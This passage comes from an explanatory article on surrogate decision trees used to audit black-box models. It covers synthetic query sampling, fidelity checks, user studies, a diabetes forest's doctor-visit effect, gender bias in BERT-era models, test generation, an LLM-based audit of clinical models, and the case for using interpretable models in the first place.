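independent inputs, where *ρ* is the correlation between the model's outputs for two inputs made from the same row. Take 1,000 inputs made from 13 patients. If the noise is so small that the model gives every copy of a patient the same class, *ρ* is 1 and the 1,000 queries are worth 13. With *ρ* at 0.5 they are worth about 26, and no number of further queries can raise that above 13/0.5 = 26. With *ρ* at 0.1 they are worth 116, but getting *ρ* that low may take so much noise that the inputs no longer resemble patients who reach the leaf.

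The PRELIM results are more encouraging. With 100 real rows and eight leaves, each leaf has about 13 rows, yet KDE improved accuracy in 76 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with 70 to 72 per cent with 400 rows. This is possibly because KDE's noise gets wider as the data set gets smaller. At 100 rows, the noise is about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to fill some of the space between patients.

The problem may therefore be worse for a small group within a large data set. With 30,000 rows, the same rule for setting the noise gives only about 0.11 standard deviations, so the synthetic inputs for a group of 13 people form 13 tight clusters. A log of real inputs doesn't necessarily help, because only about three of 10,000 logged rows would reach a leaf that receives one input in 3,125. The tree's rule for such a group must be based either on very few real people or partly on invented ones. A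 sensible compromise is to use wider noise for these groups and label their rules as less certain.

### Checking a finished tree

The checks below follow by reasoning from the failures described so far, and the experiments above did not test them as a procedure.

The first is to report fidelity on held-out real inputs and on fresh synthetic inputs side by side. The credit-default tree of Marton and colleagues would have failed this check immediately. The pair of figures also suggests what went wrong:

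| Synthetic inputs | Real inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | the tree is a fair copy of the model on both kinds of input |
| high | low | the sampler misses or distorts real inputs |
| low | high | most disagreements are where real inputs are rare |
| low | low | the tree is too small, its splits are poor or it had too few queries |

Real inputs used to measure fidelity don't need true labels, because fidelity compares the tree's predictions with the black box's. A hospital with 174 labelled test patients may have thousands of other records it could use. It should also report the fidelity of a baseline that always predicts the model's most common class. If the model classes 90 per cent of patients as low risk, a tree with 91 per cent fidelity is only one percentage point better than that baseline.

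A tree with high overall fidelity can still have a bad leaf, so the next check is to count the held-out real rows that reach each leaf and see on how many of them the tree agrees with the model. If it agrees on all 13 rows in a leaf, one can be 95 per cent confident that the leaf's fidelity is at least 79 per cent. If it agrees on all three rows in a leaf, that lower limit is only 37 per cent. If none of 404 rows reaches a leaf, the leaf probably covers less than 0.75 per cent of real inputs, and its rule describes the model's behaviour on inputs that may never occur. An auditor may still want that rule, but readers should be able to see that no held-out row supports it.

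The sampler can also be tested directly by mixing equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, training a classifier to tell them apart, and measuring its accuracy *a* on rows it hasn't seen. Apart from sampling error, 2*a* − 1 is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the set of inputs the classifier labels real. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets of inputs, so it is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 65 per cent therefore means a distance of at least 0.3. An accuracy near 50 per cent is less conclusive, because a better classifier might find a difference.

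A final check is to grow the tree again with a second generator and see which splits reappear. In the earlier example of pregnant patients, independent draws make the algorithm split on sex. A generator that adds noise to ages but leaves sex and pregnancy unchanged makes it split on age, which shows that the first split came from impossible inputs. Two trees can also differ by chance, so this check needs several trees from each generator. The choice of generator matters if trees from different generators differ more than trees from the same one. It's best to compare both the trees' splits and their predictions on real rows.

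A split that appears with both generators may still be wrong if the generators share a fault, and two generators fitted to the same 404 patients will both miss any kind of patient not in that sample. When features are correlated, as waist circumference and body mass index are, a split that disappears may not be a mistake, because the tree grown with independent draws may be the one that shows which feature the model uses. Querying the model on real rows with only one of the two features changed would help identify that feature.

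### When no real data are available

An auditor who can query a model but has none of its data can ask the owner to run the checks. The auditor sends the tree, and the owner returns the tree's fidelity on real rows and the number of rows in each leaf, without releasing any records. The auditor has to trust those figures, and the owner may need to hide very small counts to protect individuals.

The owner could also share synthetic rows. Arzamasov and colleagues suggest using PRELIM this way when privacy rules prevent sharing the originals. But the generators that worked best in their experiment stay closest to real rows. With little noise, a synthetic patient may be recognisable as a real one, so making queries more realistic weakens privacy.

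A person affected by a decision has one real input, their own. Besides that input, LORE needs the range of permitted values for each feature and preferably each feature's distribution, but not the training data. If the model's weights are available, Marton and colleagues' weight-based method is another option.

Someone with only query access to the model can still grow trees under several invented distributions and report each tree's fidelity along with the distribution used to measure it. A rule that appears under all of them probably describes how the model behaves over a wide range of inputs, but one can't tell from the queries whether the rule applies to any real person.

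## What have people learned from such trees, and when do the trees mislead?

Even a high-fidelity surrogate tree is useful only if people read it correctly. Bastani and colleagues tested how well 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could do this. Each student answered five questions about a 31-node tree for the diabetes forest and five similar questions about a rule list that imitated the same forest. A rule list is a chain of "if ... else if ..." statements in which the first statement that applies decides the outcome.

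On average the students did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. One question required them to see that only the first three rules matter for a patient taking arthritis medication, because the third rule already gives that patient an outcome. Only 65 per cent got this right, compared with 91 per cent for the corresponding question about the tree, and many of those who got it wrong kept applying later rules in the list. A tree makes this easier because a patient's path never passes through the tests that don't apply.

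A second test, using the controller that balances a pole on a cart, found no significant difference between a 15-node tree and a decision set. The students were used to reading code and didn't need any medical knowledge, so these results may not carry over to doctors. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer working paper by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, reports that even these students struggled with trees of more than 32 leaves.

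Someone can read a tree correctly and still get a wrong answer about the model. Bastani and colleagues therefore tested the forest directly on four of the five diabetes questions. They checked whether it classes patients aged 41 or over as high risk by drawing synthetic patients of that age and taking the forest's most common output. They checked whether giving up smoking lowers the predicted risk by changing smokers to non-smokers and comparing the average predictions. The tree matched the forest on all four questions, and the rule list matched it on three. For the cart and pole, both explanations matched the controller on every question.

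Four out of four is weak evidence because it is consistent with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent. The synthetic patients also came from the Gaussian mixture that the algorithm used to grow the tree, so the check would miss errors that occur only on real patients.

### What doctors found in the diabetes tree

The most useful discovery came from a branch of the diabetes tree that covered patients over 50 who had high cholesterol and had not had a medical examination before an operation. The tree classed these patients as low risk if their records showed a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain, red blood cells in the urine or a certain arthritis drug, and as high risk otherwise.

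Bastani and colleagues showed the tree to three physicians, who were surprised. None of these conditions is known to protect against diabetes, and nail infections are more common in people who have it. The physicians suggested that the entries marked patients who had recently seen a doctor, who would have noticed their age and cholesterol and recommended changes to reduce their risk. Patients with nothing in their records might not have known they were at risk.

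Bastani and colleagues checked this against the records of 9,370 patients from 375 other healthcare providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in patients who had not visited their provider in the past year than in those who had visited once. Beyond one visit, it became more common as visits increased, presumably because sicker people see doctors more often. This fits the physicians' explanation, although records alone can't prove that the doctors' advice made the difference.

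The pattern matters because a clinic might use the forest to decide whom to help. It would then stop helping some patients whose risk was low only because they had been getting help.

A ranking of features by importance would have missed this, because none of the features in the branch was among the forest's 40 most influential. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with diabetes across all patients (0.008), but it was negatively correlated with diabetes (−0.098) among those over 50 with high cholesterol. The rule list did contain a hint, since one of its rules classed patients on another arthritis drug as low risk.

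A tree for the second-largest provider showed the same effect with different entries, such as chest pain and antidepressants. This tree also split on impaired fasting glucose, an early sign of diabetes that never appeared in the explanations for the first provider. The second provider had recorded it for 10 per cent of patients and the first for only 1 per cent. A hospital that adopts another hospital's model could use such a comparison to spot differences in record-keeping.

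These findings describe a forest that was a weak classifier, with an F1 score of only 0.24 against the true outcomes. The working paper reports a more favourable AUROC of 0.84, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with diabetes than to a random patient without it. The papers list slightly different numbers of features, so the scores may belong to different forests, but one forest could have both. Only about 20 of the 174 test patients had diabetes. If the forest flagged five patients, three of them correctly, and missed the other 17 with diabetes, its F1 would be 6/25, or 0.24, but its AUROC could still be high if it ranked most of those 17 near the top. The evidence for the doctor-visit effect doesn't depend on the forest, because the effect also appears in the records of other providers.

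### A lopsided controller

Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a controller for balancing a pole on a cart. The action should not depend on where the cart is on its track, and mirroring the state should mirror the action, but the tree did not meet either condition.

They trace both faults to the simulation that produced the controller. The cart always started in about the same place, so its position and velocity were strongly correlated and the controller could use either one. The pole also tended to fall to the left at first, so the controller had mostly learned to handle leftward falls. It might therefore fail if the cart started elsewhere or the pole fell to the right, which would be easy to test in the simulator. Neither problem was apparent from the controller's reward of 200.

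### Gender bias in language models

A decision tree needs features to test, and a sentence has no predefined ones. Ozaki and colleagues therefore generated sentences from a template with the pronoun left blank, such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer." They varied the period of birth (five options), the place (nine) and the occupation (eight), which gives 22 yes/no features, such as "is a nurse", with exactly one "yes" in each group. The black boxes were four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which date from around 2019. The tree had to predict whether each model filled in the blank with "she" or "he".

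The trees relied mainly on occupation. Half of their common rules assigned "she" to a nurse. Another 46 per cent assigned "he" to an industrialist, a footballer or a boxer, and the rest assigned "she" to a fashion designer or a dancer. The sample-size bound described earlier determined how many of the 360 possible sentences to query.

These results agree with those of *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023), which extracted if-then rules from the same models. But both studies used the same kind of template, so its faults could have affected both sets of results. Blum and colleagues mention earlier work in which changing a template's tense changed the apparent link between gender and occupation.

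The same approach should work wherever someone can write a template, for example to test how a model rates job applications that differ in only a few details. The generator has to respect the groups of features, because only about 1 in 11,650 of the possible combinations of 22 yes/no answers is a valid sentence. The resulting tree describes how the model handles that template, not how it uses gender in ordinary writing. The approach is harder to apply to photographs, because readers can't interpret a test on the brightness of one pixel. Results for models from 2019 are weak evidence about current chatbots, which are far more capable and write whole answers.

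The trees also don't show whether an association is harmful. Most nurses are women, so a model that reflected the statistics would also choose "she". This association could be harmless when the model fills in a blank but unfair when it ranks applicants for a nursing job.

### Using a tree's paths to find test cases

A surrogate tree can be useful even if nobody reads it. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* uses Trepan trees to decide where to test a model. Its system, AITEST, replaces Trepan's random inputs with more realistic ones that follow relationships in the training data, such as the range of salaries at each level of education. It then spreads its test cases evenly over the tree's paths.

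The paper reports an average fidelity of about 92 per cent for its Trepan trees, with individual results between 71.5 and 100 per cent. Held-out rows reached 49 per cent of the paths on average, while the same number of generated inputs reached all of them, so the 51 per cent gain in path coverage is in percentage points. Full coverage is expected because AITEST generates inputs for each path in turn.

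One test changes only a protected attribute, such as sex, and the model fails if its decision changes. Generated inputs exposed at least one such failure on 33 per cent of the tree paths on average, compared with 17 per cent for held-out rows.

Some of these trees had more than 4,000 paths, which made them useless as explanations, but the paths still showed where to look for failures. An error in the tree can't create a false failure, because AITEST runs every test on the model itself. It can make AITEST miss a real failure if a single leaf covers two regions where the model behaves differently and all the test cases land in the same region. Some failures may also involve people who are unlikely to exist, because AITEST ignores relationships in the data that conflict with a path's limits.

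### An audit by a language model

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested a different kind of auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or "death or dependency" within six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted a single flaw in each copy. Astra audited all 32 models three times. It could get a model's prediction for any patient, but it wasn't told which models had flaws.

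| Planted flaw | Change to the model | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | log-odds 1 lower for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | the effect of a known risk factor, such as age, points the wrong way | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | log-odds 1 higher or lower above an arbitrary cut-off | 24 of 24 |

These are large flaws. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a predicted risk from 50 per cent to 27 per cent. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent, with a confidence interval from 80 to 99 per cent), missing only the smallest reversal. The interval is wide because the three runs on each model always agreed, so there were only 24 independent results.

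False alarms were much more common than Liu and Yang had expected. The runs reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60 per cent of those failed a check fixed in advance. Most of the problems that failed were real features of the model but were too small to pass. However, 15 per cent of the checkable problems did not show up in the model at all. On the eight models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem. The order of the list would have given a user some help in sorting through the reports, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

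Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. The script had an unfair advantage because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of known risk factors. But the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of problem to report, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would find kinds of flaw it wasn't told about.

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were formulas, not trees. They approximated the models more closely than an analyst's surrogates did, with an average error of 0.126 in log-odds against 0.186. But they were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42, and Liu and Yang say a clinician couldn't understand one at a glance.

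The experiment also shows that a faithful description of a model may reveal little about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships that it had extracted from the eight unaltered models. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen relationships. Many of the others were probably noise that the models had learned. A rule in a surrogate tree needs the same check on new data before anyone treats it as a medical discovery.

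The experiment didn't include surrogate trees, and a small tree could easily have missed some of these flaws. Each underestimated group held between 6 and 13 per cent of patients, and it takes two or three tests to identify such a group. A tree with 15 tests might use them all on more common differences.

### How 95 per cent fidelity can hide a whole group

Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with an income above a certain level, except members of one minority, whom it always rejects. The minority makes up 5 per cent of applicants, and all of its members earn enough to qualify. A tree that contains only the income rule agrees with the model on everyone else, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. But it is wrong about every member of the minority, and anyone who reads it will conclude that the model uses only income.

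In general, if the tree's overall fidelity is *F* and a group makes up a share *s* of the inputs, the fidelity within that group can be as low as

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1-F}{s}\right).$$

If a tree has 95 per cent fidelity overall, its disagreements with the model could all fall within one group of inputs. Fidelity would still be at least 75 per cent for a group that makes up a fifth of the inputs, but it could be zero for a group that makes up 5 per cent. Guaranteeing 90 per cent fidelity for the smaller group would require 99.5 per cent overall.

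If the data recorded who belonged to the minority, the tree-growing algorithm would probably split on membership in a case as simple as the bank's, because that single test would remove every error. The tree is more likely to mislead if it takes several tests to identify the group, or if the data don't record membership and the model uses other features, such as address and first language, as proxies for it.

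An auditor can measure fidelity separately for each group, but needs enough inputs from each one. A random sample of 738 inputs estimates overall fidelity to within 5 percentage points, but it contains only about 37 members of a 5 per cent group, so the margin for that group is 22 points. Drawing 738 inputs from the group itself brings the margin down to 5 points. Checking 10,000 groups at once with that margin would take about 2,580 inputs from each, which is feasible for a fast model if there are enough realistic inputs. However, these checks only cover groups that someone has defined.

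### Equal outputs do not show equal reasons

A tree can closely match a model's outputs without computing them the same way, although Bastani and colleagues write that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model". In their cart simulation, position and velocity were strongly correlated, so a tree that tests position could closely match a controller that uses only velocity. Their outputs would differ if the cart started at the far end of the track.

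More queries can help here. If moving the cart without changing its velocity changes the controller's action, then the controller depends on position, at least in that state. For many purposes, this kind of dependence is all that "reason" needs to mean. An applicant who wants to know whether her sex affected a decision only needs to know whether a man with the same record would have received a different answer. Queries can't show which internal steps produced an output, so someone who needs to know that has to look inside the model.

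People may also mistake the factors a model uses to predict an outcome for causes of that outcome. One question in the user study was which patients a stop-smoking programme should target to reduce diabetes risk. A tree can show whose *predicted* risk depends on smoking, but only medical evidence can show whose actual risk would fall if they stopped. For example, a nail infection lowers the predicted risk in the diabetes tree, but that is no reason to think an infection protects against diabetes.

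Because of these problems, a surrogate tree is much better at revealing a fault in the black box than at ruling one out. A suspicious rule points to a real problem if it also shows up in the model's outputs on realistic inputs, as the one about nail infections did. But even when every rule looks sensible, the tree may have left out the faulty part of the model, as in the bank example. This weakens the strongest claim made for surrogate trees. Bastani and colleagues argue that if an expert approves the tree's reasoning, the owner can deploy the black box with confidence that it is probably free of serious bias.

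### Why not use an interpretable model in the first place?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the most basic objection to surrogate trees in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), which recommends using interpretable models instead. If a small tree makes the decisions itself, people can read the actual decision rules. They don't need to measure the tree's fidelity to another model, and there is no hidden group for which the explanation is wrong.

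An organisation building its own model has this option because it has the training data. It can fit a few interpretable models, compare them with a black box on held-out data, and see how much accuracy it would give up. Sometimes it would give up nothing. A hospital with Liu and Yang's stroke data would have no good reason to choose the neural network, because logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.794 for both outcomes, while boosted trees had 0.792 and neural networks 0.789 and 0.791.

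The diabetes data are less clear. The forest had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.80 for a rule list, 0.79 for a sparse logistic regression and 0.70 for a single decision tree. The test set had only about 20 diabetic patients, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, and the forest's lead over the rule list could easily be luck. Its lead over the single tree is less likely to be luck. The best interpretable model may therefore not be a tree, even though the students in the user study found a tree easier to read than a rule list.

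An interpretable model can still learn the wrong thing. The doctor-visit effect was in the patients' records, so a rule list trained on them could have learned it too, although it would have been easier to notice and correct there.

If the black box is clearly more accurate, its owner has to weigh the extra mistakes a simpler model would make against the faults that might go unnoticed in the black box. That balance depends on the stakes. Bastani and colleagues interviewed 17 people in industry, who agreed that interpretability doesn't matter much for things like product recommendations, where a bad decision does little harm and the company can quickly test whether the model works.

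Outsiders such as regulators, journalists and patients don't have this choice, because they can't replace the model and may not have the data to train another. As Liu and Yang point out, a commercial model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions, so outsiders can only decide how to query it. If they have a specific question, such as whether changing an applicant's sex changes the decision, querying the model on matched pairs of applicants is simpler and safer than growing a tree. A tree is more useful when they don't yet know what to ask. The physicians, for example, had no reason to ask about nail infections until they saw them in the tree.
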